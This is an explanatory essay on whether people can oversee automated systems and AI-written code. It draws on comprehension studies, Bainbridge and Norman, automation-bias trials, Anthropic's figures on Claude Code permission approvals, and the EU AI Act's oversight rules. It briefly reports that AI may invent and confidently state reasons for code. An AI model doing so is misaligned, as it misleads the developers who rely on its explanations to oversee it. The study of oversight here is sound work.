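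Two of the 14 developers had typed hardly any of their code but were as quick as those who had written theirs by hand. Their teams had instructed the agent to always follow a layout they already knew. This fits de Groot's finding that chess masters remember positions with familiar patterns. A developer may be able to keep track of far more AI-written code if the agent always puts things where the developer expects them.

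Other practitioners' accounts are weaker evidence. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One article warned that ten-minute fixes turn into four-hour investigations when nobody understands the system, but this is a single writer's illustration. The number of articles peaked in March 2026, the month after a post by Storey popularised the term, and many of them respond to her, so they are not independent reports of the same problem. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and industry engineers, each with 30 to 40 people. Participants no longer considered manual review a reliable safeguard because they had seen developers accept AI-written code with so little scrutiny. This is informed opinion, and it agrees with He and colleagues' records of declining human review.

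### Code that somebody else wrote

Developers have always worked on code they did not write. Qiao and colleagues cite estimates that developers spend 52 to 70 per cent of their time understanding existing code before they change it. Storey acknowledges that developers copied solutions from websites without understanding them long before AI. She thinks the new problems are how quickly the gap between the code and developers' understanding of it can grow and how hard that gap is to detect.

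Oertel and colleagues' results partly support this more relaxed view. Developers who have prompted for code, judged it and integrated it understand it much better than code they have never seen. A developer who would otherwise have inherited a colleague's code may therefore understand the AI's code better.

However, a developer who doesn't understand a colleague's code can usually ask the colleague. Suppose ten developers each write a tenth of a program. Each finds the other nine-tenths unfamiliar, but every part has an author who can answer questions. If AI writes all ten parts, each developer knows about as much as before about the other people's parts, but the best-informed person on each part knows less. Going by Oertel and colleagues' figures, that person would find 80 per cent of planted errors instead of 89 per cent. The loss on any one part is modest, but it affects the people the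 rest of the team relies on.

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared AI to the compiler. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but most later stopped writing machine code. The comparison only partly fits. A compiler translates a language with exact rules, so its output is either right or wrong. Asking an AI agent to "add refunds" leaves many decisions open, and the developer may not learn how the agent made them.

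### Asking AI to explain the code

Developers can also ask an AI what the code does. An AI may be able to write something without being able to judge whether it is right, and developers in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) describe learning with AI as one way to bridge that gap. But most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply through AI than by reading, research, and trial and error, though one described it as a personal tutor.

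An AI can work out what a routine does from its code, but it may be unable to tell why the team wanted it that way. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that some reasons are only in developers' heads, where the model has no access to them. According to an article reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues, AI may instead make up a reason and state it confidently. Storey warns that AI-written explanations of AI-written code can make a team appear to understand a system when it doesn't, which makes the lack of understanding harder to notice.

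*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool meant to keep developers informed while an agent works. The tool draws a map of the program, with a box for each thing the program does and labelled arrows showing how they work together. As the agent changes the code, the map updates and highlights the boxes just affected. Clicking a box or arrow brings up an explanation.

Sixteen developers used an agent to add three features, one after another, to a program that converts text into web pages. Eight had the map, while the other eight had only a chat window. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the 15 minutes allowed. The developers then answered questions about the features they had just added, and could look at the project as they did so. The median score was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

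Both groups earned 44 points in total on the comprehension questions, so the map made little difference to overall comprehension, though it may have changed what people understood. The group with the map earned 37 of its points for knowing how parts of the program related to one another, compared with 27 for the group without it. The group without the map earned more points for knowing exactly where things were in the code. People with the map also kept up their pace on the later tasks, while those without it took a median of 4.5 minutes longer than on the first one. With eight people in each group, these patterns are only suggestive, and an AI marked the answers.

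The scores were low even though every program passed its tests. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so it is unknown how much better a developer who wrote the code by hand would have scored. A tool that makes checking easier helps only if people want to check, and all eight people with the map admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

Other tools, such as Ivie, place explanations closer to the code. Ivie attaches short explanations to newly generated lines, and Qiao and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can help people understand new programs. But access to an agent that can explain its code may not be enough. Six of Balepur and colleagues' agent users asked the agent to explain the code, and they averaged 64 per cent on the questions, about the same as students who pasted the task's wording into their prompts, though they may have asked because they were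 already struggling to understand the code.

### Whether the gap is large enough to weaken oversight

The clearest measured loss is in noticing errors. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants reading code missed 28 of the 140 errors planted in their AI-assisted programs, 75 per cent more than the 16 of 140 they missed in programs they had written themselves. That makes reading a noticeably weaker safeguard for AI-assisted code. In practice, developers would also run their tests, which catch many errors, such as a reversed condition.

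The evidence on correcting faults is more mixed. Balepur and colleagues' agent users could still extend their programs about as well as the other students. But in Latif and colleagues' sessions, three of the 14 participants could not find the relevant part of an application they had built less than an hour earlier. If the shop's developer had the same trouble while refunds were going to the wrong customers, the shop would lose money for as long as the search took.

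Tests help least with faults that lie between parts of a program, such as the two meanings of "cancelled" in the shop's refund and privacy routines. To anticipate that fault, somebody has to know both routines. Oertel and colleagues planted errors only inside single methods, so their figures provide little evidence about faults between parts. In a large program, a developer who has delegated most of the writing may be at a bigger disadvantage in finding these faults, or at hardly any disadvantage if careful design keeps the parts separate.

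A modest gap matters more if developers use the time they save to write more code. At the speeds Oertel and colleagues measured, a developer with AI could write 1.7 methods in the time it takes to write one by hand. If each method started with the same number of errors and reading were the only check, about three times as many errors would get past the developer in the same working day. A developer who used the ten minutes saved to reread the code might well catch more errors than one who wrote it by hand.

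## Whether a person can supervise a machine that outperforms them

A developer's new code does nothing until somebody accepts it, so a slow review only delays the work, but an aircraft or a chemical plant keeps running while its operator works out what is wrong. Engineers often automate systems like these because a computer controls them better than people do, yet they usually keep a person in charge in case the computer fails. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists were asking whether anyone can do that job well.

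### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often give a machine's supervisor a job that nobody could do. She wrote mainly about process plants in which a computer handled normal operation and an operator had to take over when something went wrong.

She argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how one person will manage them. Automating the easy parts of the work can also make the difficult parts harder.

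One reason is that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. An expert who has spent months only watching the plant may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when the plant is malfunctioning and needs better control than usual. If the temperature then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or a clumsy correction is the cause.

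People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing lately. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this.

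Bainbridge called watching for faults an "impossible" task for people. She cited experiments by the psychologist N. H. Mackworth as showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. "Impossible" is a little strong, since Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals after the first half hour but still caught most of them. Operators could well do worse, though, in a plant where the signal may come once a year.

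Bainbridge thought a further irony was more serious. If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

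This last step holds only if the operator has no better information than the computer. A baker can't check how a computer sets fifty burners, but can see that the bread is burnt. The baker notices only after the batch is ruined, and a delay like that would matter far more in a reactor. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest for the irreversible mistakes that worried Wiener.

### What her remedies cost

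Bainbridge suggested ways to reduce each of these difficulties and acknowledged their drawbacks. Operators need alarms for rare events, and perhaps "alarms on alarms", but a mass of flashing red lights confuses people, as it did at Three Mile Island. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. She therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously.

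Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant can shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. An operator may have time to work out what is happening if a failure takes several minutes to develop, but if it takes a few seconds, as some failures in a nuclear reactor do, only a reliable automatic response will help. Bainbridge thought engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

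Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires an accurate, expensive one. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so the paper recommends that training concentrate on general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice at work, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

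If operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide by methods and at a rate they can follow, even if faster methods exist. This is close to what Michie asked for, and likewise reduces performance. Following the computer also takes effort. Bainbridge described a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's.

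### Norman's reply

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of this diagnosis. But he thought the trouble came from poor feedback to the crew, not from automation itself.

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one of its right-hand engines. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it no longer could. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

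Norman asked his readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked on having to correct the plane more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. From the captain's point of view, somebody or something else is flying the plane in both cases, but the autopilot compensates without alerting the crew.

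He supported this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane came in too low on Cape Cod and crashed. The first officer had called out warnings, but the captain did not reply. The captain, who was president of the airline, hardly ever replied, so the first officer did not realise that he was incapacitated and possibly already dead. United Airlines had earlier staged such emergencies in a simulator, with captains who pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the planes hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Evidently, people can supervise other people poorly too.

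Better feedback has to do more than make information available. In a third case, from 1987, fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot was turning the control wheel to keep the plane level. Everyone could see the wheel, but the captain noticed its position only after the second officer pointed out a puzzling fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, where the second officer did not notice the wheel despite having read the accident report.

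Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build automation that gives pilots the right information at the right time. A programmer could easily add a warning for this fuel leak, but the next problem would be different. Existing systems either gave too little information or irritated pilots like a "back-seat driver". He concluded that automation could take over from people but could not deal with every abnormal situation or keep them informed. He therefore argued that designers should make it either less or more intelligent.

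His remedy works best against inattention and ignorance of the plane's current state. A crew that knows an engine is failing doesn't have to judge each of the autopilot's corrections, so Bainbridge's higher-level supervision also becomes more practical. But if the pilots have forgotten how to fly with one weak engine, a timely remark gives them more time without restoring the skill.

### Why flying became safer anyway

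Accident rates in modern airliners had been falling as automation increased, and Norman noted that people usually credited the automation. Engines, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same period, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the decline came from automation. Even if automation caused the whole decline, Bainbridge could still be right that it makes pilots worse at taking over.

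Suppose 1,000 dangerous situations arise in a year and crews flying by hand mishandle 2 per cent of them, causing 20 accidents. Automation then deals with 950 of the situations. The crews, now out of practice, mishandle 10 per cent of the remaining 50, causing five accidents. Crews have become five times as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation, yet accidents have fallen by three-quarters. If the automation could deal with only 750 situations, the same crews would cause 25 accidents, five more than without automation.

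Aviation therefore shows that a system can become safer even if its supervisors become less capable, provided the machine handles enough on its own. It is weaker evidence that people can supervise a machine that outperforms them well. Airlines also pay for many of the remedies Bainbridge recommended. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators and fly in pairs, and investigators study crashes so that designers can correct the causes. Few offices that buy an AI system do anything comparable.

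### Automation bias

Bainbridge's operators miss faults because they are bored or out of practice. People can also overlook a machine's mistake even when they are alert and have the evidence in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research.

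*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

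Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given correct recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8 to 20. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

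Some of that loss may not be automation bias. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored it would still have lacked the correct advice available to the other group, and the trial had no group without AI to show how much that advice helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment that also measured how 223 healthcare workers performed without advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below their accuracy without advice.

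Experts can also be misled by a machine's errors, though less often than inexperienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

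The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Explanations from the machine do not reliably help, and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation. Warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 doctors, in which those who saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal beside each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher. This supports Norman's emphasis on feedback, although the signal came from other AI models.

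### Doubting a machine that is right

People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. It found automation bias rates of only 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in the two samples, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice is also a failure of oversight, and it does more harm as machines improve.

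Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and a share e of them are wrong. The overseer catches a share h of the errors, but also overrules a share f of the correct decisions. Supervision reduces the total number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

An overseer who catches half of the errors can afford fewer and fewer false alarms as the machine gets better:

| Machine's error rate | Share of correct decisions the overseer can overrule before adding errors overall |
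|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

If a machine is wrong once in a hundred decisions, an overseer is worth having only if they overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its correct decisions. This assumes that missing an error is as bad as overruling a correct decision. If a missed error could kill someone and a false alarm would only delay a shipment, a much more suspicious overseer can still be worth having.

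The formula also shows that a person can usefully supervise a machine that is better on average, if the person can recognise the machine's particular mistakes. The second officer on the leaking plane could not have balanced it as smoothly as the autopilot did, but he was reading a fuel gauge that the autopilot was not using.

### How people supervise AI agents

Overseeing an AI agent involves many small decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of sessions in which a person works with the agent start with permission requests switched off, so nobody approves individual commands.

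Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. To test whether people read the commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

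The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, 13.6 per cent is so far from adequate supervision that these factors are unlikely to explain the difference. The decline within a session resembles Mackworth's finding, though the testers had to respond to every request, while his volunteers mostly watched.

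People are much more critical of plans than of commands, and reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections only reflect a change of mind, and a good plan can still lead to a dangerous command. But reviewing a plan takes one decision, while reviewing the commands may take fifty, and a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. Reviewing plans is a practical form of the higher-level judgement that Bainbridge described.

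Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises to above 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop.

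Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting, given in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But an agent that doesn't wait for approval also gives people more to interrupt, while new users can stop it by refusing a request. The figures also can't show how many turns somebody should have interrupted but didn't, and people who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up.

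Long, complicated tasks are harder to follow, and people tend to be least involved in the most complex ones, where their own understanding is likely to be weakest. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the length of the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

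Most of these actions are easy to undo, which limits the damage for now. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8 per cent of about a million actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still around 8,000 actions, and an overseer who approves them out of habit offers little protection.

### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, makes human supervision a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and in medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

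- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

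These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

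Some of these demands are realistic. A stop button that leads to a safe state makes a lift easy to oversee, and engineers can test whether it works. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

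*Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the law makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although a system's design and the conditions in which people use it also cause the bias. For example, the hospital, not the software company, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but authority doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when the machine is wrong.

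AI agents fit the rules poorly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of oversight assume a system that classifies something and gives the result to a person. A bank employee who receives one credit score can consider whether to overrule it, but an employee supervising an agent may have to review hundreds of actions in an afternoon, each of which looks harmless.

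It will also be hard to tell whether a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a screen has an override button and that staff have attended a course, but neither shows that the staff would notice a mistake. Inspectors could measure that directly by planting errors in normal work and counting how many the overseers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. They would then have to decide what score is good enough, since Article 14 sets no minimum.

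## Whether design can keep software within human grasp

Rules like the EU's require people to oversee complicated systems, but designers can also change a system so there is less to oversee. Programmers have tried this since the 1960s. Some restricted the kinds of programs people should write, while researchers in AI laboratories mostly built tools to help people cope with complicated ones.

### Programs short enough to reason about

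Dijkstra blamed the software crisis on growing ambition and wanted programming methods to suit the limits of the human mind. In *Programming Considered as a Human Activity*, a talk from the 1960s, he said he had "only a very small head" and had to live with it.

Dijkstra's main target was the "goto" statement, which makes the computer jump to another line of the program. Two managers of programming departments in different countries had independently told him that the programmers who used it most wrote the worst programs. When he tried writing programs without it, they took more effort at first but were shorter and clearer in every case.

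He attributed the improvement to its being easier to check that a program will stop. No general method can determine this for every program, so programmers have to convince themselves each time. Unrestricted jumps let a program run forever in many ways. Without them, it can do so only if a loop never ends or a procedure keeps calling itself.

By 1972 Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only "intellectually manageable programs". Among other rules, nobody should write a loop without proving that it ends and stating a relation that stays true each time it repeats. Programmers call this relation an invariant. The following program, which raises x to the power n, shows how one works:

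```
r = 1
b = x
e = n
while e > 0:
    if e is odd:
        r = r * b
        e = e - 1
    else:
        b = b * b
        e = e / 2
```

With x = 3 and n = 5, the program finishes with r = 243, which is right. But one correct answer says little about other numbers, and it is hard to see from the text why the method works. The invariant explains it:

r × b^e = x^n

A reader needs five checks:

1. At the start, r × b^e is 1 × x^n, so the relation is true.
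2. If e is odd, the new value is (r × b) × b^(e − 1), which equals r × b^e.
3. If e is even, the new value is r × (b²)^(e/2), which also equals r × b^e.
4. Every repetition makes e smaller, and e never falls below zero, so the loop ends.
5. When it ends, e is 0 and b^0 is 1, so r equals x^n.

These checks cover every whole number n from zero up, provided the machine can store the results exactly. Testing could never cover them all. The reader also doesn't have to trace the program's possible routes. A loop that repeats twenty times, with two branches to choose from each time, has up to 2^20, or about a million, routes. A third branch would raise the maximum to about 3.5 billion but add only one check.

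Dijkstra thought that with good abstractions, the effort of designing a program need grow only in proportion to its length. He saw no reason why it must grow with the square of the length, as some people had suggested, so that a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort. He called proportional growth an assumption that experience had not yet disproved.

The assumption depends on what he called non-interference. The five checks are useless if another part of the program can alter e while the loop runs. A reader of a program with a hundred such pieces may need only a few checks for each if the pieces are independent, but has to consider thousands of pairs if any piece can interfere with any other.

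The practical evidence on Dijkstra's method is mixed. It can clearly produce reliable programs, but it didn't make most software reliable. Mills reported in *Structured Programming*, a retrospective written at IBM, that many sizable programs had run for a year or more with no errors detected. He added that such results were not universal, and blamed the inertia of industry. Those programs may still have contained errors, and they may have come from unusually good teams. Rosenberg quotes a 1979 article by D. H. McNeil, who thought the quality of software was still "disgraceful" despite structured design, except in special cases.

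### Putting decisions behind a boundary

A programmer who adds one line may have to consider a file format, a shared variable and the requirements of three other routines. The mathematician Jacob Schwartz (1971), in *What is Programming?*, called the amount of information needed to choose a line its context complexity. He argued that the chance of choosing the line correctly falls rapidly as this amount grows, and becomes practically zero at a threshold that is not very high for anyone. He thought a team was no better off than one person. Its members can divide up the lines, but someone still has to make each choice with everything relevant in mind.

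Schwartz gave no measurements. He proposed getting around the threshold by describing the same program differently, so that each choice depends on less. A part can be as complicated as necessary inside if its description from outside is simple.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) proposed a rule for dividing a program into modules, parts that one person or team could work on separately. Programmers usually drew a flowchart and made each processing step a module, which Parnas considered almost always a mistake. He told designers to begin with a list of difficult decisions and "design decisions which are likely to change" (quoted in *On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules*, a 2016 blog post about the paper). Each module should then hide one of these decisions from the other modules.

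Parnas's example was a program that makes an index by rotating the words of every line and sorting the results alphabetically. The line "The Humble Programmer" also appears as "Humble Programmer The" and "Programmer The Humble". A design based on steps has modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing, and all of them work directly on the stored text. If the characters are packed more tightly to save memory, every module has to change. In Parnas's design, one module stores the lines and the others request characters from it, so only that module has to change.

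*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* explains that the module that makes the rotations can also store them differently without any change to the sorting module. The benefit depends on which decision changes, though, since a new input format affects only the reading module in either design.

The shop's billing program had no such boundary, and it lost a customer's address because its refund code and privacy routine used "cancelled" differently. In Parnas's kind of design, one module would handle orders. The refund code would use it to record that the customer had been repaid for one item, and the privacy routine would use it to check whether anything remained to be sent. Neither would depend on how the module marks an order.

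Information hiding helps programmers work within the limits of short-term memory, because they have to remember only what crosses a module's boundary. But designers must guess correctly which decisions will change. If the billing program's designers had never imagined a partial refund, they might have hidden the invoice format and left the meaning of "cancelled" exposed.

### A system for one person to master

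Dijkstra and Parnas wanted each piece of a program to be clear but did not limit the number of pieces. Daniel Ingalls, who helped create Smalltalk at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, did set a limit. Smalltalk was a programming language with its own screen, editor and filing system. In *Design Principles Behind Smalltalk*, Ingalls (1981) wrote that a system meant to serve the creative spirit "must be entirely comprehensible to a single individual". He was concerned more with creativity than with safety, and argued that any part users could not understand or change would eventually get in the way of something they wanted to make.

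Smalltalk's designers tried to keep software within human grasp by applying one idea throughout the system. Everything, from a whole number to a window on the screen, is an object that responds to messages. To add 5 to a number, a program sends the number the message "+ 5", and the number's own code does the addition. In a traffic simulation, a programmer can add a street sweeper without changing the procedures that deal with vehicles, as long as the sweeper responds to the same messages as a car.

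Smalltalk builds everything from objects. The main benefit is that people spend less time memorising new things, because they can reuse one rule throughout the system. Ingalls even thought there should be no separate operating system, which he defined as "a collection of things that don't fit into a language". Smalltalk's debugger is also made of objects, so a user can open it and study it like everything else.

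But understanding a large program takes more than learning the rule. If a line sends the message "move" to a vehicle, the reader can't tell from that line whether the code for cars, trucks or street sweepers will run. This saves work for the programmer who adds the sweeper, but someone who later wants to know why traffic has stopped may have to look in several places. One person may therefore be able to understand any part of a system but not predict how the whole will behave.

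Paul Fernhout (2006), in *Design Principles Behind Smalltalk, Revisited*, objected to designing for an isolated individual and wanted systems to support the creativity of groups. His objection is fair for a bank or an airline, which needs more software than one person can master. But it is easier to check whether one person understands a system, because that person can try to explain it from beginning to end. In a group, everyone may assume that someone else understands the parts they don't.

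### Tools for programs that had already grown too large

Researchers in AI laboratories were less willing to limit their programs. At MIT, Terry Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that could discuss a world of toy blocks in English and move them on instruction. Rich and Shrobe (1974), in *Understanding LISP Programs*, reported that even after several rounds of tidying, only a few experts could safely change some parts of SHRDLU's code. If researchers could barely manage SHRDLU, they had little chance of managing the far more intelligent programs their field was aiming for.

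Winograd called the obstacle the complexity barrier. Rich and Shrobe describe the "A" system he proposed in *Breaking the Complexity Barrier again* (Winograd, 1973). It would combine the programmer's editor and debugging tools with a store of knowledge about the program. Programmers would add notes on the conditions each piece of code needed and its purpose. The system could then answer questions about how the program worked and point out problems with changes as programmers made them. It could also run code slowly with every check switched on, or quickly with none.

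Rich and Shrobe gave an example of a fault that such knowledge might reveal. A routine in a program like SHRDLU needs a particular kind of list. An ordinary check can confirm that the routine has received a list, but only a tool with information about the list's purpose can detect that it is the wrong kind. The shop's two meanings of "cancelled" are a similar fault, since both routines use a valid word.

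The main limit on people's grasp of software is memory. Rich and Shrobe thought a machine was better suited to keeping track of a program's interactions and goals, because most people can't hold them all in mind. They planned an assistant that would behave like a junior colleague, asking questions, checking details and writing the trivial parts. They did not expect programs that write software from an English description to help much in the near future. They also pointed out that Winograd had not explained how the parts of his system would work, and said that filling in the details was "anything but trivial".

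*The Reactive Engine Paper* (Winograd, 1974) argued that every programmer should have a whole computer, so that it would have enough computing power to work out what its user wanted. *Beyond Programming Languages* (Winograd, 1979) argued that programmers increasingly assembled and changed existing software instead of writing new algorithms. It concluded that they needed systems that described what components did and how they fitted together, not just a better language for writing instructions.

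Some of these tools existed by 1986. Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik worked at the same Xerox centre as Ingalls. Their *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Programming* (1986) describes browsers that draw a program's structure as a diagram, which the programmer can change by pointing at it. It also describes gauges that a programmer can attach to a running program, as an electrician attaches a voltmeter to a circuit. In a traffic simulation, one gauge might show a car's speed and another the fuel in its tank. The programmer can watch both without searching a long printout or altering the simulation.

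Bobrow and Stefik thought such tools were helping computer scientists "to regain a sense of control" over increasingly complex systems, but acknowledged that there was no dependable way to measure how much the tools helped people understand a program. That gap matters because someone can feel in control while monitoring the wrong thing. In the later test of Vibe-GUIDE, a map of the program barely changed developers' overall comprehension scores.

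Their article also gives an example of how a programmer can read a clearly displayed rule at a glance and still fail to predict what the program will do with it. The programmer tells a rule-based system that if X is the brother of Y, then Y is the brother of X, which is true when both are men. But to find out whether Danny is Rusty's brother, the system may check whether Rusty is Danny's brother, which leads it back to the first question in an endless loop.

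### Clear programs in obscure systems

Rosenberg thought that even the best of these methods dealt mainly with programs, when the harder problem was the wider system of programs and people. Structured programming and verification (proving that a program meets its specification) could remove coding errors, but they could not show that the specification expressed what people wanted, or that they should have given the job to a computer.

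Verification could also make matters worse. If a verifier produces a proof that is longer and harder to follow than the program, its users have to trust the verifier too. Rosenberg warned that a complicated verifier could add another layer of incomprehensibility between people and their programs. Proof checkers with small kernels have largely resolved this concern, but not the point about specifications.

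Rosenberg may have underestimated how much a technical method can reveal about a system's purpose. Rosenberg's own thesis reports Barbara Liskov and Valdis Berzins's argument that writing a formal specification brings out details that an informal one leaves vague. Someone who had to define a "cancelled" order exactly would probably ask whether the term covered an order with one refunded item. That question is about how the shop works, and the answer would be useful even if nobody proved anything about the code.

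Rosenberg's preferred remedies mostly concerned how people organise their work. Rosenberg wanted designers to tell users where a system falls short of its specification, managers to refuse to add small improvements to a finished version without a full round of testing, and people to consider using a computer for only part of a problem. This advice is sensible, and it addresses the users and purposes that verification leaves out. However, Rosenberg gave no evidence of how well it worked, and a manager under pressure can ignore it as easily as any rule about loops.

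### Whether people spend the gain

When people have a tool for managing complexity, they may use it to build something more complex, as the law of stretched systems predicts. If every remedy leads to larger programs that need another remedy, design can never keep software within human grasp.

Several of the people who proposed remedies expected better tools to lead to more ambitious programs. Dijkstra warned that programming would remain very difficult, because better tools would free programmers to attempt problems still beyond them. Rich and Shrobe wrote that each advance in machines or languages had produced a new generation of more complex programs. They called it a well-known phenomenon that "stronger formalisms breed more complex programs", and gave SHRDLU as an example. This didn't trouble them much, since they wanted to build programs far more complex than SHRDLU.

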